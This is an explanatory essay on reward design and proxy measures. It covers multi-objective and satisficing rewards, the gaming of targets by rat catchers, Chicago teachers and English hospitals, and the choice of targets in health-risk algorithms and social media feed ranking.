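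The balanced style never scores highest, because whatever the weights, either the fast or the gentle style scores at least 5.5. But a designer who requires at least 4 on each aim would choose the balanced style, because it is the only one that meets that requirement.

This limit applies to weighted sums, but other single-number rewards can avoid it. If the taxi's reward at the end of a trip is the lower of its two scores, the balanced style earns 5 and the others earn 1. This reward requires memory, because the taxi has to track both scores until the trip ends.

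The result also depends on whether the standard applies to every trip or to the average. A taxi whose driving style is chosen by coin toss, either fast or gentle, averages 5.5 on both aims. It passes an average standard of 4 and beats the balanced style, although every trip scores 1 on one of them.

Minimum standards also solve the two-room puzzle without memory. The designer counts red and green presses separately and requires at least one of each. Both acceptable policies pass, and pressing the same button twice fails. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that, for any set of policies that each always take the same action in the same state, some collection of separate rewards can pick out that set.

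### Budgets, risk and fairness

Limits on averages are harder to put into one number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives the example of an animal that should gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Suppose a day in an open field yields 10 units of food with a 10 per cent chance of meeting a predator, a day in a hedge yields 2 units with no risk, and the budget is an average risk of 5 per cent. The best plan is to toss a coin each morning to choose between the field and the hedge, which yields 6 units on average and uses the whole budget.

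No reward makes the coin toss the only best plan. If the reward subtracts a penalty for each percentage point of risk, the field is better when the penalty is below 0.8 units of food, and the hedge is better when it is above. At exactly 0.8 every plan ties, including choosing the field every day, which exceeds the risk budget. The budget violates independence because the designer prefers the hedge to the field, which is too risky on its own, but prefers a coin toss between the two to always choosing the hedge. If the limit applied to each day separately, the designer could simply rule out the field.

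Risk is a more mixed case. A designer may value each extra unit of something less than the one before. The reward can then be the increase in, say, the square root of the total so far. This again requires memory, but it supports Silver and colleagues' claim. A penalty on variance behaves differently. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. When the score is the average total minus 3 times the variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1.

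Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and point out that, with memory of the first payment, a reward can produce this behaviour. But the penalty also violates independence, because the agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1 and yet prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. The penalised agent also gives up the chance of a 2 without gaining anything, since always choosing 1 never leaves it with less than 1. That seems a better reason to drop the penalty than to drop the condition.

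Fairness can conflict with independence too. Suppose a hospital robot has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal need. Giving it to either patient is equally good, but many people would think it better to toss a coin than to pick one. Under independence, the toss can be no better than giving the dose to either patient directly. The usual solution is to count the toss as part of the history, so that "the patient got the dose after a fair draw" and "the patient got the dose because the robot picked her" are different outcomes.

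Vamplew and colleagues raise a more practical concern, which is that people disagree about values and change their minds. Engineers who fix the weights during training may be making a choice that should belong to others. An agent that learns about each aim separately can prepare policies for many trade-offs, and the people responsible can choose among them and change their choice later without retraining the agent. This advantage holds even if a single number could have expressed the final choice.

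### Replacing maximisation with minimal criteria

Hamidi and Deacon would go further and give up maximisation as the model of what living things pursue. They argue that evolution also works through minimal criteria, under which an organism is either viable or not, and viable kinds spread into new niches without competing for a single highest score. They object that nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, so completeness, the requirement that any two options be comparable, fails. They accept that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and they do not dispute the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

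This is not very convincing for a designer, who has to compare two policies to choose between them for one machine, whereas evolution works without ranking grass against grasshoppers. A pass-or-fail test on each history is also easy to turn into a reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The proposal is more convincing as a warning about what such a reward encourages. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for collecting at least 100 pebbles can still raise its expected reward by collecting more, in case it has miscounted. A designer who would be equally happy with any policy that has at least a 95 per cent chance of collecting enough cannot express that preference with a reward, because any reward that ranks a 95 per cent chance above 90 also ranks 99 above 95. The economist Herbert Simon called accepting whatever is good enough "satisficing", and Vamplew and colleagues note that some AI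 safety researchers prefer it to unbounded maximisation.

But a minimum standard doesn't determine which of the passing policies the system will adopt, and some may be bad in ways the standard doesn't cover. It is also unclear how best to compute with such goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare about a dozen ways of representing goals. They class satisficing as more expressive than ordinary reward but list its computational advantages as "Unknown". Ordinary rewards allow dynamic programming, which calculates the long-run value of each state from the values of the states that follow it, and many learning algorithms depend on this method.

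### Expressible but unknown

Both main theorems come with a method for constructing the reward, but the methods need information that a designer seldom has. The algorithm from Abel and colleagues takes a full description of the environment and a set of acceptable policies, and it returns a matching reward or reports that none exists. Even a grid of 100 squares with four moves has about 10⁶⁰ policies. The method from Bowling and colleagues starts from the designer's preferences, including the exact odds at which a gamble between arriving on time and crashing is as good as arriving late. People struggle with much simpler questions, such as what dollar value to put on a scuffed wall.

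The designer also has to know where the system will operate. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Even in a known environment, a natural reward can be slightly wrong. Abel and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with a goal in one square and fire in another, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent learned a policy that did not quite match them. With a reward constructed from the acceptable policies, it learned one that did.

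Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that describing a squirrel as maximising a single reward for "survival" doesn't help anyone write a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. They think designers will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than one that captures everything. For the taxi, that would mean scoring punctuality and comfort separately, setting a minimum score for each, and deciding whether each minimum applies to every trip or only to the average. The designer would still have to measure comfort, and a score based on sudden braking would not reflect the discomfort of a passenger frightened by a smooth but very fast ride.

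## What happens when schools, hospitals and researchers are judged by one measure?

Schools and hospitals, like the taxi's designer, rely on measures that leave things out. Their staff also know which measures they are judged by and can change what they do to raise their scores.

### A bounty on rats

In spring 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The catchers brought in far more rats over the following months, but the population underground seemed no smaller. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead, offering anyone in the city one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. People then noticed live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. After the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the population surged.

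*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this episode to introduce a general account of how proxies diverge from goals, which it extends to addiction and animal signals. A regulator, here the colonial government, has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The proxy and the goal diverge when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are several ways to produce it, some of which bypass the goal. People could get tails by killing wild rats, but they could also cut off the tails and let the rats go, which removed no rats, or breed rats, which added to the problem. Ways that bypass the goal often seem to take less effort, so people tend to find them. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more of these shortcuts, though they say that nobody has rigorously tested this.

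They call any widening gap between proxy and goal "proxy failure", even if results on the goal still improve. In a narrower sense, the term applies only when pursuing the proxy makes results on the goal worse, so the Hanoi bounty counts only if it left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

A commentary published with the article disputes their reading. The French had built European sewers in a tropical city, which gave rats an ideal home, and then sent local people in to clear out the rats. The commentary argues that the goal was impossible and that residents who cheated were coping with an unreasonable demand, not simply maximising their income. It cites an experiment in which participants misreported a coin toss for money when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and fair.

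This may well be right about people's motives and about why the rats kept coming. But it does not explain the farms, since breeding rats was worthwhile only because the government paid for tails. Nobody knows how many rats the farms added, because counting the rats in the sewers was not feasible.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 new leaders of the Chicago public schools attached more serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. They put low-scoring schools on probation and made some low-scoring pupils repeat a year. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the results of more than 35,000 classrooms from 1993 to 1999 for signs that teachers or administrators had tampered with the answers.

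One sign is a big gain followed by a slump, because altered answers leave pupils with nothing to build on the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

$$\text{score} = g_t^2 + (1-g_{t+1})^2$$

where *g*ₜ is the rank this year and *g*ₜ₊₁ the same pupils' rank the next. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 1.71. A class that stays at the 95th percentile, as it might after a year with a very good teacher, gets only 0.91.

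The other sign is an odd pattern of answers, such as half a class giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In ordinary classes the two signs rarely occur together, so the researchers counted the classes that showed both and subtracted the number they would expect by chance. They estimated that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases when they tested it by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class.

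After 1996 cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms and did not rise in the others, which suggests that the new penalties caused the increase.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives average reading gains since the previous spring, in the test's units. The citywide average gain on the original exam was 14.3.

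| Classrooms | Gain on the exam | Gain on the retest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | −8.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | +0.5 |
| Random choice (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | −2.3 |

The random classes lost 2.3 points, so the retest itself may have lowered scores slightly, but the most suspicious classes lost seven times as much. The second row is perhaps the most worrying because its pupils had learned about half as much as the average Chicago pupil, and the altered answers hid this from anyone who might have helped them. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, a later study of long-run outcomes, found some evidence that pupils whose teachers had inflated their scores in middle school were more likely to drop out of high school than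 similar pupils.

Still, cheating accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the rise in Chicago's scores, according to the Chicago Reporter's description of an earlier version of the research. The rest could reflect better education or more practice at this particular exam. The retest cannot distinguish the two, because it was the same kind of exam. Telling them apart would take a separate test that nobody had a reason to teach to. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that accountability raises achievement, and others in which schools shifted teaching away from untested areas or placed more pupils in special education. Chicago left many special-education pupils' scores out of its official calculations.

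### Waiting times in England

From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organisations a single star rating that summarised about 50 kinds of targets, with a few key ones that included waiting times. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. The other UK countries had no such system, so Bevan and Hood (2006) could compare them with England in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

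The reported improvement was large. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, even though more people were coming. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

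The ambulance figures suggest that the consequences of missing the target mattered more than the target itself. From 1996, ambulance services across the UK were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) point out in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that only England made this target part of a ranking, the star rating. In 1999–2000 some English services managed only 40 per cent. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the rating, the worst service managed nearly 70 per cent.

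In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. That was up from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients also noticed some improvement.

Part of the discrepancy may come from false records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. At these services, the number of recorded responses jumped at eight minutes and then dropped. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found that three had deliberately misreported waiting lists.

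A hospital that keeps accurate records can also meet a target by shifting effort away from work the target doesn't cover. One major hospital reached its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits.

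Publishing surgeons' death rates also tempts them to choose easier cases. Bevan and Hood put the typical death rate for surgery at about 2 per cent. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year would expect two deaths, and a third death would raise the recorded rate to 3 per cent. Anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Adjusting the rates statistically for patients' risk cannot fully solve the problem when a single death makes so much difference.

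Finally, staff may come to treat the number as the purpose of their work. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the effect of a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. In many places patients could no longer book an appointment further ahead than that. A routine check-up booked two weeks ahead would have counted as a failure of care, even if that date suited the patient.

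Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how far worse care elsewhere had offset it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, later estimated the effect of the four-hour target on patients. A very large number of emergency visits ended just before the four-hour mark. The researchers estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target, then compared what happened to patients with what they expected under that distribution.

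The target shortened affected patients' stays in the department by an average of 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. It also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, apparently partly to meet the target, since the extra admissions used few resources. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3 per cent, partly because more of these patients would have died by then anyway.

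Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved those lives. Gruber and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing groups of patients. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, but raised their chance of admission by similar amounts. Its effect on admissions differed between patients who arrived at more and less crowded hospitals, but its effect on waits was similar. The reduction in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits saved the lives.

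The estimate assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were otherwise like the rest, and the researchers found little difference in the characteristics they could observe. The study covers only emergency patients, so it does not measure any harm to people whose operations hospitals cancelled. Even so, a 14 per cent fall in deaths is strong evidence that a target can do good while staff are gaming it. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, also had "no doubt" that the English approach had reduced waits.

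### Why a weaker bonus can be better

The eye hospital had a target for only one of its two kinds of appointments. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published what became the standard model of this situation. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. A bonus for the measured task encourages more work on it, but it also means the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the other task.

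Suppose a teacher spends *a* hours a week preparing pupils in tested skills and *b* hours on untested ones, such as how to plan an essay. The school pays a bonus of *s* for each hour's worth of improvement in the tested skills. The teacher chooses *a* and *b* to make this total as large as possible:

$$s\,a + 6(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^2 + ab + b^2\right)$$

The first term is the bonus. The second is the teacher's satisfaction, which is the same for both kinds of work. The last is the strain of working, and its middle part, *ab*, means that every hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of skill, so the value of what they learn is *a* times *b*.

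| Bonus *s* | Tested hours *a* | Untested hours *b* | Total hours | Value of learning *a* × *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

With no bonus, the teacher divides the time equally. A small bonus increases learning, because the extra work on tested skills more than makes up for the lost hour on the others. At a bonus of 3, pupils learn only as much as they did with no bonus, although the teacher works two more hours and the school pays for the improvement in scores. At 6, the teacher only prepares pupils for the test. A principal who looked only at scores would see them improve at every step.

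The result depends on the two tasks competing for the teacher's energy. Without the *ab* term, the teacher would spend six hours on untested skills whatever the bonus, and a larger bonus would not harm the pupils. The result also depends on pupils needing both skills. If the school cared only about total hours, the largest bonus in the table would be the best. The full model adds another reason to keep the bonus small, since measured results depend partly on luck and most workers dislike pay that does too.

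John and colleagues report that economic models of this kind repeatedly imply that the more a measure can distort behaviour, the weaker the best incentive becomes. Economists have used this to explain why so many companies pay fixed wages with no bonus for measured performance. That explanation assumes that a common business practice is sensible, which economists tend to believe because competition should eliminate practices that aren't.

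However, a strong incentive is not necessarily too strong. In 2011–12, English hospitals that missed the weekly emergency target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. That was a severe penalty, but waiting time was closely connected with survival. At the eye hospital, new and follow-up patients needed the same doctors' hours, and people in either group could lose their sight if neglected, much as in the bottom row of the table.

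### Publication counts and famous problems

Unlike schools and hospitals, research has no single authority that sets the target. Funders, universities and journals all use counts of papers or citations, and they would struggle to agree on what good research is. John and colleagues use academic publishing as one of their examples for this reason, and point out that a measure can go wrong there even if nobody tries to cheat.

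Suppose half of all laboratories work carefully and publish two papers a year, and the other half work quickly and publish four. Students adopt the methods of the laboratory that trained them, and universities hire each laboratory's students in proportion to the papers it publishes. Quick laboratories will make up two-thirds of the next generation, four-fifths of the one after that and eight-ninths of the third. No researcher has changed how they work, and each may believe in their methods. Real hiring committees also read papers and ask colleagues' opinions, so the change would be slower, but a rule against misconduct would not stop it.

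On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a related concern about AI in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding, and they think that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

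They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good measure because nobody could do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study those ideas, simplify them and eventually put them in textbooks. An AI system can now deliver a proof without anyone having gone through this process, and companies often announce results before anyone has had time to write them up properly or credit earlier work. In John and colleagues' terms, it is now possible to produce the proxy, a solved problem, without achieving the goal, new ideas that other mathematicians can understand and use.

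Part of a problem's value may also come from trying to solve it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but while looking at the gaps between successive cubes, he discovered that if one takes the differences between successive *n*th powers, then the differences between those, and so on, the numbers eventually all become the same.

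More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. A community could work through an AI system's proofs in the same way.

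The declaration is a warning by experts, not a measurement. Mathematicians can still learn from a proof that nobody has yet understood. Harm would arise if proofs arrived faster than people could study them, or if students no longer had a reason to attempt hard problems. The medallists fear both, but a rise in the number of solved problems would not necessarily lead to either.

### What keeps a measure useful

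John and colleagues stress that pressure on a proxy often produces only a partial failure, partly because the proxy may be hard to improve without also advancing the goal. A hospital can falsify its waiting times, but if it really treats a heart attack patient sooner, the patient benefits even if the manager only wanted to meet a target.

A measure can become inflated and still be informative. If every teacher raises every grade by the same amount, an employer can still tell who did better, at least until too many pupils have the top grade. People also care about things other than the reward. In the bonus example, the teacher spends time on untested skills only because the work is satisfying. John and colleagues cite research suggesting that outside rewards can weaken this kind of motivation, in which case a bonus would do more damage than the table shows.

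The regulator may also be harmed by using a bad measure. A company whose bonuses encourage the wrong behaviour will lose money, and it must change the scheme or risk bankruptcy. An apocryphal story about a Soviet factory shows what can happen without that risk. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a single enormous nail when they rewarded weight. A business that relied on customers could not have survived by selling either product.

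Public services rarely face bankruptcy, so they depend more on someone checking the figures. Soviet supervisors were judged by the same numbers as the factories they supervised, and they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood saw a similar risk in England, where ministers also wanted to report shorter waits. Nobody systematically audited the figures behind the star ratings, although many came from the organisations being rated.

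## What happens when a prediction or ranking system is given a convenient target?

Rat catchers, teachers and hospital managers changed what they did because somebody was counting it, but a measure can also fail when nobody reacts to it. Many learning systems predict something about a person or a post, and an organisation uses the predictions to decide who gets help or which posts people see first. A system's target is the quantity it learns to predict, and designers often choose one that is already in their records. If the target differs from what the decision is about, predicting it more accurately may not improve the decision.

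### Predicted cost and medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The tool predicts the cost of a patient's care in the next year from their insurance claims in the current one, without using race. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

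The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with their bills and medical records for the year the software was predicting. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were also worse.

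The difference arises because Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. The researchers also cite evidence that some doctors are biased and that Black patients trust doctors less. Even a perfect forecast of cost would therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

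To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data with the same method: one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then took the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, using patients held back from training, and calculated what share of each outcome these patients accounted for.

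| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, and the best and worst models are less than five percentage points apart on every outcome. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. A developer who compared the models only on total cost would have chosen the cost model and seen no sign of a problem.

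The paper also reports a simulation in which the share of Black patients among those automatically referred rose much more, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally healthy. This required knowing how many conditions each patient turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict.

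The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Doctors, who made the final decision for most patients, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

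Cost was an understandable target because the programme was partly meant to save money, and an actuarial review of the ten most widely used algorithms measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. According to *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), a paper on knowledge and judgement in AI, forecasts of spending can inform an insurer's prices and reserves but may be the wrong basis for deciding who would benefit from extra care.

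The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the count may understate their needs too. Extra nursing also may not help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that it does, but checking this would mean comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

### When several targets are defensible

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, used a partly artificial version of the health data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They combined the predictions of cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions into a weighted average, and searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These weights were 95 per cent for chronic conditions, 5 per cent for total cost and zero for avoidable cost. The patients selected this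 way still accounted for a reasonable share of each outcome.

Choosing weights to favour one group is easier to defend here because each target had its own justification and the medical records showed that the cost model was passing over sicker patients. It may still look like deciding the answer in advance. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also counted the patients whose places depended on which model the hospital used. Changing the mix of targets affected far more patients than switching between almost equally accurate models of one target.

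A convenient target can also lead a model to predict something nobody intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracy in a claim as the target, which also covers honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, including some defined by age and disability.

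Coston proposes a statistical test for such cases. The designer names a quantity that the model should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the model predicts the intended outcomes better than it predicts that quantity. In one example, a model uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. If one student's grades were above the median and another's were below, the model gives the first student a higher score 63 per cent of the time. If one student is white and the other is not, it gives the white student a higher score 89 per cent of the time.

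The model failed the formal test, in which race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of students. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93 per cent of people in the data were white and a model with no information about them could predict race with little error. The same problem may explain why a version trained to conceal race also failed. Comparing pairs of students avoids this problem, and that comparison still points to race for the original model.

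### How a feed ranks posts

A social media platform has far more posts than a user will read, so it needs a number to sort them by. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do with each post. A simplified version is

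$$\text{score} = w_1\,P(\text{click}) + w_2\,P(\text{reply}) + w_3\,\mathbb{E}[\text{minutes viewed}]$$

where *P* is a predicted chance, 𝔼 is a predicted average and the platform chooses the weights *w*. Real systems often add hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Suppose a click counts 1 and a minute of viewing counts 2, and the platform is deciding how much a reply should count.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
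|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 30% | 1% | 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| A political insult | 20% | 10% | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

Changing the weight of a reply in the ranking formula from 10 to 2 moves the recipe above the insult, even though the predictions stay the same. Those predictions may be perfectly accurate, but the formula gives the same credit for a reply that thanks the author as for one that calls the post disgusting.

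*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, a 2026 study of X, formerly Twitter, found that the feed promotes engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats often reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more of these posts. The data fit this explanation, but no experiment has yet tested whether it is the cause.

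### The audit of Twitter's feed

Angry posts might spread because people like them, or because people follow angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to separate these explanations. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, usually with the two feeds mixed together. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

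The researchers measured effects in standard deviations of the ratings of tweets in the chronological feed. Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to their authors' political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Readers felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also slightly more happiness.

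For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. So neither the accounts people follow nor what they say they want fully explains Twitter's selection of political tweets. Yet Twitter's earlier internal experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform.

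The audit measured what Twitter's ranking selected at one moment and how people felt just after reading individual tweets. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to rate tweets they might normally have scrolled past. It is also unclear whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation over up to three months. Those experiments could not detect changes in what people post, because an author who learns that anger gets attention will post differently to everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

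### Adding surveys and quality ratings

Platforms can add other terms to the sum, such as a prediction of whether a user would say in a survey that a post was worth their time. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used this prediction in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Facebook later added a prediction of whether a user would dislike a post, based on actions such as clicking the X in its corner. The change reduced inflammatory viral posts by 8 to 10 per cent and raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3 per cent.

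Platforms also use quality ratings, which give a post the same score for every viewer. Using these ratings can reduce activity at first but increase it later. When Facebook removed some of its quality terms for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but within three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

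Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms saw similar long-term benefits from at least some survey questions, but they know of no clear public evidence for this. Surveys also have weaknesses as a target. Few people answer them, so platforms must predict most of the answers, and one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and real responses. On five-point scales, people almost always choose 4 or 5. Wording also matters, since people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

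Ranking by people's accurate answers may still favour something the designer does not want. From roughly 20 tweets that each participant had rated, Milli's team selected the ten the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about the same amount towards opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Because there were so few tweets to choose from, the experiment cannot show what a platform could achieve with its full supply.

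Engagement still provides information that surveys lack, because it exists for almost every user and shows what people choose to do. In 2020, when researchers gave some users largely chronological feeds for three months, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. This shows that removing ranking altogether can make a feed worse, but it does not prove that engagement ranking improves quality, since the platforms' usual ranking also included quality terms.

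Some kinds of engagement are also more informative than others. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run. Workshop participants found that long comments and bookmarks predicted a user's return better than quick reactions did. But returning is also a proxy, because people can keep using a service they wish they used less.

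It is unclear whether a less hostile feed reduces engagement. In one experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), a more diverse feed reduced toxic posts while users enjoyed the platform just as much. In another, people who saw fewer hostile posts on X spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Milli's team cites a study of down-ranking hostile posts that found no fall in likes or shares.

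### Comparing targets before choosing one

Before choosing a target, a designer can run the comparison that Obermeyer's team made, looking especially at the outcomes and groups that the favoured target leaves out. For a feed, the candidate targets might be replies, viewing time and survey answers. The designer would compare how much hostility each resulting feed contains, how often it shows opposing views, and what different groups of users say about it.

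This comparison is necessary even when the two targets are highly correlated. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool that Meta has used to diagnose and choose proxies, warns that a proxy can be strongly correlated with the real outcome and still give systematically wrong estimates, as happened with the cost model.

The comparison can only reveal problems that somebody thinks to look for. It also has to run long enough. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and on that schedule YouTube would have seen the fall in viewing but not the recovery.

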